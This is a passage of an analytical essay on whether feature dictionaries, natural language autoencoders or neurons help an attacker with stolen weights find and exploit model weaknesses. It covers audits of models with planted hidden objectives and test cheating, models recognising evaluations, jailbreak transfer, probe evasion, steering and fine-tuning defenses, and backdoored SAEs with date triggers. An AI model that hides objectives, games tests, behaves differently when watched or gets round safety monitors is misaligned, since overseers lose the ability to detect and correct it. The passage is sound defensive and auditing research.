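1 − (15/16)ⁿ

which passes 50%, the SAE's success rate, at n = 11. The figure of 1 in 16 is rough because it comes from a single success, and 11 runs would produce up to 110 guesses instead of 10. Still, an attacker can test guesses automatically on a private copy, so the extra ones cost little.

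Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE's list included features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to the behavior, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A topic feature can help an investigator find where to look, but the investigator still has to work out what the model does wrong there.

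### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

Behaviors that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, interpretable part of its representations, whereas natural behaviors may be more diffuse. In their results, how a behavior was planted affected success more than any tool did. Average success across tools was 29 points higher for the easiest group of models (51.3%) than for the hardest (22.2%), while the best tool improved on ordinary chat by 22.5 points.

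*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) is another recent study of models with planted behaviors, which researchers call model organisms. In a summary of what such studies have measured, *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists both Szablewski and colleagues and Marks and colleagues as reporting how often the planted behavior appears, but not as checking whether the model's activations still look natural. It argues that a good test model should reliably show the behavior, keep its general abilities, and not have obvious, unrealistic signals in its text or activations. Such a signal in the activations would make the behavior easier to find with an SAE or any other tool that reads activations, so success in an audit might not carry over to natural behaviors.

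Other planted behaviors are too weak to be a fair test, so a failed audit doesn't always mean the tool is inadequate. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. This doesn't directly affect the results above, because they concern the Llama versions, all of which showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama.

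In one respect, planted behaviors are harder for a dictionary to reveal than natural ones. A natural behavior is already in the model during SAE training, so the SAE may learn the relevant features. Goodfire's dictionary was trained on Llama without the planted behaviors, so it could learn relevant features only where those behaviors reused concepts that Llama already had. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, because there is no complete list of natural behaviors to check a dictionary's findings against.

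### Behaviors that someone can already describe

When people already know which behavior they want to detect or produce, dictionaries have usually done worse than methods that learn from examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench in 2025 to compare these approaches on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to take the difference between average activations on texts with and without it, the same calculation that produces the refusal direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

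Arad and colleagues replied that earlier tests had chosen features badly. Choosing them by their effect on the output made SAE steering competitive with some methods trained on labeled examples, though not with prompting. This is a convincing defense of SAE steering, but it doesn't help someone reading a dictionary to find unknown weak points, because the usual labels don't describe a feature's effect on the output.

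Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in 2025. Linear probes on the model's activations were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The team also failed to use SAEs for other difficult kinds of detection and to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. It gave SAE research a lower priority because of these failures and the defects that researchers were finding in dictionaries, such as absorption and missing features, though its members disagreed about how much weight the detection results deserved.

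The team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared perfectly well-behaved in tests of misconduct because it was very good at recognizing tests. A simple difference between activations was enough to work on the problem without a dictionary.

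### Discovery and control

Some researchers conclude that SAEs suit discovery better than control. To control or detect a known behavior, one can collect examples of it and compute a direction from them. An SAE is trained without such guidance, so it will rarely produce a better direction for a concept that someone has already specified, but it may produce features for concepts that nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team's few successes with SAEs were mostly either narrow or involved discovery. A tool that only supplies leads can also be useful despite gaps and rough labels, because investigators check the leads by other means.

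The argument is plausible, but the evidence for SAEs is much better when investigators already know that a model misbehaves and want to find out why than when they don't know it misbehaves at all. OpenAI's team already knew that its fine-tuned models gave malicious answers when it used the dictionary to find the toxic persona feature. Anthropic was examining known misconduct in Claude Mythos Preview's coding sessions when it found that features for avoiding suspicion were active. Both teams had transcripts of the behavior, so they could narrow millions of features down to those active in the transcripts.

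Enumerating weak points means finding behaviors that nobody knows about, and the audits are the closest test of this. SAEs have had one clear but modest success in these audits, with the model that opposed AI regulation. In the hidden-objective audit, the SAE that worked depended on the model's own training data. So although SAEs are better at discovery than at control, they aren't necessarily better at discovery than other tools.

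### Describing activations in sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which replace the list of features with ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents them as an answer to the complexity of what SAEs and similar tools produce. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

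1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², as it does for an SAE. The researchers measure success by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

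which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always right. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person. The two models could in principle invent a private code, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and later penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. Shuffling, paraphrasing or translating the descriptions had little effect on the reconstructions, which is good evidence against a private code.

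#### Audits

The team gave its auditing agents an NLA trained on the same generic text as the SAE. Using only the NLA and ordinary conversation, agents could find the hidden objective of the model that Marks and colleagues had made. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and read descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA's training text did not include it. The NLA probably had an advantage because it began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained some information about the study. An attacker with the same weights would have the same advantage.

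The NLA helped agents explain the model's odd habits but didn't significantly increase the number they found. An NLA trained at a later layer often produced text about particular habits but not about the reward-model biases behind them. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the documents about the Oxford study, the search alone worked well and adding the NLA didn't help.

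NLAs have also helped explain behaviors that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began its answer, which suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. As in the SAE successes, the researchers already knew about the behavior and were looking for its cause.

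#### Detection and steering

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized when it was being tested. They applied the NLA to 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, though some differences were within the noise.

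Steering with an NLA means editing a description, reconstructing activations from the old and new versions, and shifting the model's activations in the direction of the difference. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had written a rhyming couplet about a carrot that ended with "rabbit". When the team changed the description to be about a mouse and a house, the couplet changed to match about half the time. In another, the instructions asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. These experiments show that the descriptions capture something that affects the output, but the team doesn't present NLAs as an improvement on existing steering methods.

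#### False statements and cost

NLAs often make false statements about the text the model has read. For example, an NLA's output for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs across neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. Claims about what the model believes are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. SAEs leave less room for fabrication because they apply only a simple calculation to the activation, although the label someone attaches to a feature can be wrong.

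The two methods can also work together. In one test, a calculator tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The team then traced how SAE features influenced the reply and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool call, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

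Compute limits what an attacker could do with an NLA. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took 16 H100 GPUs a day and a half, or 24 GPU-days, after the initial training on summaries. That is affordable, and an attacker may not need to train one, because the team has released NLAs for several open models. Using an NLA takes more compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. A 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens, whereas an SAE can process large bodies of text with little compute.

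An NLA also doesn't provide a list. It describes the activations it is given, so an attacker needs text on which the model already represents the weak point. A dictionary can contain a feature that was never active in any text the attacker has tried. This gives dictionaries an advantage over NLAs for enumeration, but the model's own neurons share it.

### Reading the neurons directly

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron computes a number a from the model's current activation and adds a × w to that activation, where w is a direction fixed in the weights. Like a feature, a neuron has an activity level and a direction, but it is already part of the model and requires no extra training. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all. Reading a description of every neuron, at five seconds each, would take 27 days without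 a break.

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed hopelessly polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that this was largely a mistake. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, with 2 to 4% unexplained. Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how weak activations are treated, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

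Other groups have reached similar conclusions by different means. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output. Two of these researchers also led the work on AxBench. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's activations. In its samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

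Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when the text concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic to anyone who reads only the text that activates it, even though its effect is the same in both cases. Its automatic description doesn't include "John". Labels for neurons can therefore fail in the same way as labels for SAE features, by describing the input and omitting the effect.

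#### Finding text that activates a neuron

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful better descriptions could be in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron, then wrote a description of it. Another model, given only the description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. More impressively, new text based on the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

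In ContextBench, GPT-4o had seldom managed this with SAE features when given only their labels and top passages. The two results suggest that an attacker may no longer need an SAE or a gradient-based search to get text that activates a chosen part of a model. They don't show that neurons are easier to activate than features, because the models and the methods of writing descriptions differ.

#### Detection, steering and audits

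*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap, compares neurons in open models with trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the text that activates them, their descriptions and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

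Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. The original and fine-tuned models have the same neurons, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron across the two. This is harder with SAEs, because fine-tuning can make an old dictionary inaccurate and a newly trained one will have different features. But comparing neurons requires the original model, and an attacker who steals a company's finished model may not have an earlier version.

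In another case, Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An attacker might well want to know this, and finding it out required the models' weights but no dictionary.

Unlike dictionary features, neurons don't depend on the random seed of a second training run, and together they account for the block's whole output, so there is no reconstruction error. But there isn't a separate neuron for each behavior. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. An exploitable behavior could also be spread across many neurons.

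It is also uncertain how far the findings apply beyond open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's work to apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but points out that nobody outside those companies knows whether it does. An attacker who had stolen one of these models could test whether the findings apply to it.

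### What a dictionary adds for someone with the weights

Anthropic's interpretability team has become less interested in complete inventories. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misconduct that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. The team shifted partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because models have been involved in real incidents that need explaining, including cyberattacks on people and systems.

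Lindsey doesn't say that SAEs failed, and they suit monitoring fairly well because they take little compute to run. But both priorities start from a model's activity on particular text. To map a model's exploitable behaviors, an attacker would need the complete inventory the team used to pursue, and fewer people are now working on one.

A dictionary therefore adds little for someone who has the model's weights. If they already know which behavior they want, they can get a better direction from a set of examples than from searching through features. If they want to know why a particular transcript went wrong, a dictionary can help, though an NLA may be easier to read. If they want to browse the model's parts, they can use the neurons, which are already in the weights and which AI agents can describe.

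A dictionary would be most valuable for a behavior that doesn't come up in conversation, however varied the prompts. The hardest AuditBench models come closest to this case. They learned their behavior from sample conversations and received the more effective training against confessing. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on these models than ordinary chat, and none, including the SAE, did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. Dictionaries could still do better on natural behaviors, or with an SAE trained on the finished model, but so far no audit has shown a dictionary finding a behavior that a thorough set of prompts would miss.

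## Would a weakness found in a copy work on the deployed service?

A weakness found in a copy may well exist in the deployed service too, but a message that exploits it has to get past defenses that the copy doesn't have. The attacker's chances depend on how closely the two models match and on which defenses the owner has added. The owner can also use a feature dictionary to strengthen the service, though simpler defenses sometimes work just as well.

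### What the service adds

If the prankster has an exact copy of the bank's model, the same text produces essentially the same activations in both. But in the bank's assistant, a system prompt comes before the customer's message and changes the activations that follow. The effect can be large. For example, Llama 2 7B's default system prompt prevented most harmful answers even with the refusal direction removed. An attacker who doesn't know the system prompt can at least test a message under many plausible ones, which takes little effort on a private copy.

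Large providers add several more layers. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Adam Gleave of the safety research organization FAR.AI lists monitors on the input, the model's reasoning and the output, activation probes, and checks on whole accounts. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first filter that takes little compute.

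Gleave warns that probes make the layers of defense less independent, because they read the same activations that the model uses. Text that changes how the model represents a request might therefore get past both the model's refusal and the probe. This could help someone who has stolen the weights, because they can train a similar probe and test their attacks on it.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a filter alone can stop by checking jailbreak prompts for four open chat models with OpenAI's moderation service. Safety was scored from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning no harmful content. The filter raised the average score from 58 to 82 for 12 fixed types of jailbreak, but only from 19 to 38 for an automated attacker that revises its prompts after seeing the model's replies. A filter can therefore stop many prompts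 that work on a copy without one, but many still get through when the attacker keeps revising them.

Owners can also respond after an attack. Hadley (2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. An attacker therefore has a reason to use a working jailbreak sparingly. Gleave says banning accounts is less effective because resellers sell new ones cheaply.

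*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed services, although testers eventually broke every system they tried. CNAS (2026), a think tank, reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defenses over 1,700 hours. They found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful questions.

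These comparisons don't show how well a closed service would resist someone who had stolen its weights, because closed services, unlike open models, both have extra layers and keep their internals secret. CNAS attributes some of the difficulty of attacking them to the secrecy, so stolen weights would presumably help. But Gleave describes newer automated searches that need only the service's replies, which makes a copy less necessary.

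### Does the dictionary still fit?

A company that builds on an open model often fine-tunes it first, so a public dictionary may describe a slightly different model from the one the company deploys. As described earlier, fine-tuning can leave most features intact or make a dictionary useless, depending on how much the model changes.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on this in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of tampered dictionaries. Before tampering with any dictionary, they replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions while the model wrote programs, testing one layer at a time. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, normally solved 67.6% of the 139 programming tasks. With SAEs from Llama Scope, which were trained on the base version of the model, the median across 32 layers was 20.1%, and individual layers ranged from 0% to 68.3%.

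The difference between the raw and chat versions may not be the main cause. Qwen3 1.7B also used SAEs trained on its raw version and still solved a median of 63.7%. Some middle layers of Gemma 3 4B did poorly even though its SAEs were trained on the chat version.

A standard measure of fit gave no warning about Llama. It compares the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text in three conditions:

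loss recovered = (error with the activation removed − error with the reconstruction) / (error with the activation removed − normal error)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. At the three layers tested in each model, Llama's SAEs scored 96 to 99% and Qwen's scored 22 to 77%. Yet Llama lost far more of its programming ability. Anyone checking whether an old dictionary still fits should therefore test it on the kind of text they care about.

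A dictionary for the raw version can still be useful for the chat version. Assogba and colleagues built a jailbreak defense from public dictionaries, described below, and it helped in all four of their chat models. The gains were smaller in the two models with raw-version dictionaries (6.5 and 9.4 points) than in the two with chat-version ones (14.3 and 17.1), but four models are too few to attribute the difference to the dictionaries. Across 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer, neither sparsity nor reconstruction error reliably predicted how well the defense worked.

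### Do messages carry over from one model to another?

An attacker who can't get the service's weights may look for weaknesses in a different model and hope they also work on the service. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) is an interview with Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI. Its summary describes jailbreaks found on small open models that transferred directly to the most capable commercial models. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* also reports that jailbreaks written with a small open model often worked on GPT-5. But Gleave says that text optimized using one model's internals transfers less well than it used to, because companies' training methods now differ more.

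These accounts are compatible. A persuasive message may work on many models for the same reason it would work on a gullible person, while text tuned to one model's internals may depend on details that other models don't share. Text written to activate a particular feature is tuned in this way, so it would probably transfer relatively poorly.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often attacks made for one model work on another, using six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. They used two automated searches, one with gradients and one without, to find text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The gradient search's text had a median success rate of 55.0% on the model it was made for and 8.75% on other models. For the gradient-free search, the rates were 19.4% and 15.3%.

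Without any added text, the models complied with a median of about 26% of the requests, so adding text made for another model usually worked worse than the request alone. In four of the six models, the second search's text did worse than the request alone even on the model it was made for. The study is good evidence that this kind of text transfers badly, but more natural messages might do much better.

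Saiyed and colleagues argue that attack texts transfer because they activate a shared set of SAE features. If so, an attacker could use a dictionary to predict which texts will transfer. To measure the overlap between two texts, they took the most active features in each and divided the number found in both sets by the number found in either. Overlap averaged 0.36 between two attack texts, 0.09 between an attack text and a random one, and 0.33 between two random texts. Attack texts therefore had little more in common with each other than random texts did. The features can distinguish the two groups, but this comparison doesn't explain why an attack transfers.

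### Steering against jailbreaks

The owner of a service can use the same dictionary to change the model itself. Assogba and colleagues developed a method for this called CC-Delta. It compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside jailbreak wording. The words of the request are identical in both, so any change in their features must come from the text around them. For each feature and each pair of prompts, the method computes

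d = (average activity on the request alone) − (average activity on the same words inside the jailbreak)

It discards features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect formatting, and keeps those that change consistently in one direction. It then ranks them by

R = |median of d| / (standard deviation of d)

Suppose someone puts three recipe requests inside a fictional story. A cooking feature whose activity falls by 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 scores 2.0/0.2 = 10. Another feature, whose activity falls by 0, 1 and 8, scores about 1/4.4 = 0.23, even though its average fall is larger.

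While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts the top features back toward the levels they have without the jailbreak. The shift is the same at every token, so the team can convert it into a single vector in advance and add that to the activations without running the SAE. CC-Delta is therefore ordinary steering along a direction chosen with the help of the dictionary.

The team learned the features from five types of jailbreak and tested the method on the 12 fixed types and the automated attacker. The table gives safety scores for the fixed types. For CC-Delta, the scores come from the safest settings that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than 10 points.

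| Chat model | No defense | Reminder to behave responsibly | CC-Delta | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta's main drawback was that it made models worse at following instructions. Their instruction-following scores fell by 6.8 to 9.4 points, while their general knowledge scores fell by less than 3. O'Brien and colleagues lowered general knowledge scores much more by amplifying a single refusal feature. CC-Delta can reach safety scores of about 99, but the models then follow few instructions and mostly write poorly organized or unintelligible text.

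CC-Delta also beat similar steering without a dictionary in all four models, so the dictionary helped, though only by 0.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. But the input filter scored higher in every model, and in Llama so did a reminder in the prompt, which adds practically no overhead. The comparison somewhat favors the filter because it doesn't count harmless messages the filter would block. An owner could use all three together.

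The automated attacker adapted to the defended models' replies, but it had no information about the defense and no access to the models' internals. CC-Delta raised the average safety score against this attacker from 19 to 31 under the same 10-point limit, and to 58 under a 25-point limit. A much stronger attacker, with the weights and a public dictionary, could build a similar steering vector, add it to their own copy of the model and search for messages that still work. The team did not test this kind of attacker.

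The features that CC-Delta chose would have been hard to find by reading their labels. The top feature in Llama had a label about freedom of speech and assembly, but others had labels about music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java code. Jailbreak wording reduced the activity of all 25 top features, and most of them never activated inside a jailbreak. This fits Swain and Dutta's finding that jailbreaks can silence features that contribute to refusal. An effective defense often required tens or hundreds of features.

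### Fine-tuning with SAE signals

The owner can also use a dictionary to retrain the model. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues ran about 10,000 public jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts that worked activated more features at the end of the prompt than those that failed. The team suggests that these extra features interfere with the model's refusal.

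They then fine-tuned the model to make successful jailbreaks look more like failed ones in the dictionary. For each successful prompt, training reduced

‖f(successful prompt) − average f(failed prompts)‖²

where f is the list of feature activities at the prompt's last token. The team adjusted only the layers before the one that the SAE reads.

On 1,988 held-out prompts, jailbreak success fell from 46% to 7%. The model's general knowledge score fell by only 0.09%, and it refused 3.0% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 3.5%. For comparison, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a filter that screens inputs, flagged 48.3% of the adversarial prompts.

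This test resembles the prankster's situation because the prompts that worked on the original Llama are like messages found on a public copy. About 90% of them failed on the fine-tuned model. If 9.6% of the original 46% still worked, that accounts for only about 4.4 of the remaining 7 percentage points. The other 2 or 3 points must come from prompts that had failed before, perhaps because the model's answers or the grader's judgments vary from run to run.

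The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so new kinds of jailbreak might succeed more often than the ones tested. The main results don't compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, so they don't show how much the SAE contributed. In a second experiment, the team used the method to help Llama answer questions about garbled speech transcripts. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the garbled text but also by 7.9 on clean text, which suggests that much of the benefit there came from fine-tuning in general.

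Suresh and colleagues used fixed prompts and did not test an attacker who knew about the defense. Fine-tuning makes an attacker's old copy less useful, but someone who obtained the new weights could search them for new weaknesses.

### Running the model through an SAE

Saiyed and colleagues took a more direct approach by placing a public SAE inside each of their six models, without retraining the models. Everything after one layer then worked from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Of the three defense studies' main tests, only theirs included an attacker who knew about the defense and had full access to it. That attacker searched for attack text directly on the model with the SAE in place.

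Median success fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for the gradient search and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the other search. The averages for the gradient search show what happened in more detail:

| Text added to the harmful request | Original models | Models with an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| Text found on the original model | 59.4% | 17.5% |
| Text found on the model with the SAE | 26.8% | 23.2% |

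The knowing attacker succeeded 23.2% of the time, far less often than against the original models. But the SAE also halved compliance with plain requests, where there was no attack to disrupt, so it may have made the models less able to write any useful answer, harmful or not. The team didn't report a test of general ability, and Ahlers and colleagues' results for Llama show that a reconstruction can do a lot of damage.

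In Gemma 2 9B, attack text from the original model worked 0.9% of the time when the SAE kept about 11 features per token and 21.2% when it kept about 310. The team concludes that keeping fewer features blocks attacks, but it also discards more of the information the model needs, which could also explain the lower success rate.

The team also ran 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts with and without the SAE. With it, the share of answers rated harmful fell from 23.2% to 16.0% on one classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% on another. A keyword check detected almost no refusals in either case, so the answers may have become vaguer or less coherent, although keyword checks miss many refusals.

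An attacker might also succeed by searching for longer. When the team tripled the length of the search, text found on the original models still did poorly against the models with an SAE. However, an attacker who knew about the SAE would search on the model that has it. For text found that way, the longer search raised the success rate against the original Llama 3.1 8B from 24% to 64%. The success rate against the Llama with the SAE would show whether the SAE still protects the model from longer searches.

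### Tampered dictionaries

Placing an SAE in a running service also creates a new risk, because the owner has to trust whoever made it. Ahlers and colleagues showed that a tampered SAE can change a model's behavior without changing the model's weights. Their demonstration used a harmless behavior, adding a line that prints "Hello World" to programs.

The models never added the line with the original SAEs. With a tampered SAE at a single layer, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B added it in a median of 88 to 92% of tasks. The team also tried to make the behavior depend on the year mentioned in the prompt. At the best layer in Gemma, the model added the line for 2024 but not for 2023 in 98.6% of tasks. Medians across layers were much lower, at 9 to 14%.

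Most of the usual quality checks barely changed:

| Check | Change after tampering |
|---|---|
| Active features per token | less than 0.01 |
| Reconstruction error | rose by at most 4.2% |
| Loss recovered, Gemma and Llama | between −0.5 and +0.4 points |
| Loss recovered, Qwen | fell by 1.1, 3.7 and 16.3 points at three layers |
| Programming tasks solved, median change | −1.4 points in Gemma, −0.4 in Qwen, +12.2 in Llama |

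Two tests of how well the features work for editing a model also gave nearly the same scores as before the tampering. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the tampering either, because it didn't change which features respond to a given activation.

The 16.3-point fall at one of Qwen's layers is a clear warning sign only to someone who has the original SAE for comparison, because the tampered SAE still scored 60.5%, well above the 21.5% of an untampered SAE at another layer. Llama solved more tasks with the tampered SAEs than with the originals, though far fewer than without an SAE.

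The danger arises when the SAE's output goes back into the model. An owner who only reads the features doesn't change what the model does, and some forms of steering are also less exposed. CC-Delta adds the reconstruction error back in, so the new activation is

h′ = h + (reconstruction after the shift) − (reconstruction before the shift)

CC-Delta cancels out tampering that affects both reconstructions equally, so only changes to the directions of the features it shifts remain. Saiyed and colleagues' defense lacks this protection because it replaces the whole activation. This follows from the formulas, but neither team tested it.

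Ahlers and colleagues recommend that developers sign their SAE files and that users compare the model's behavior with and without the SAE on a wide range of prompts. They suggest varying details that shouldn't matter, such as dates, but did not test how well these measures work. A tester who never tried the year 2024 could easily miss the conditional version.
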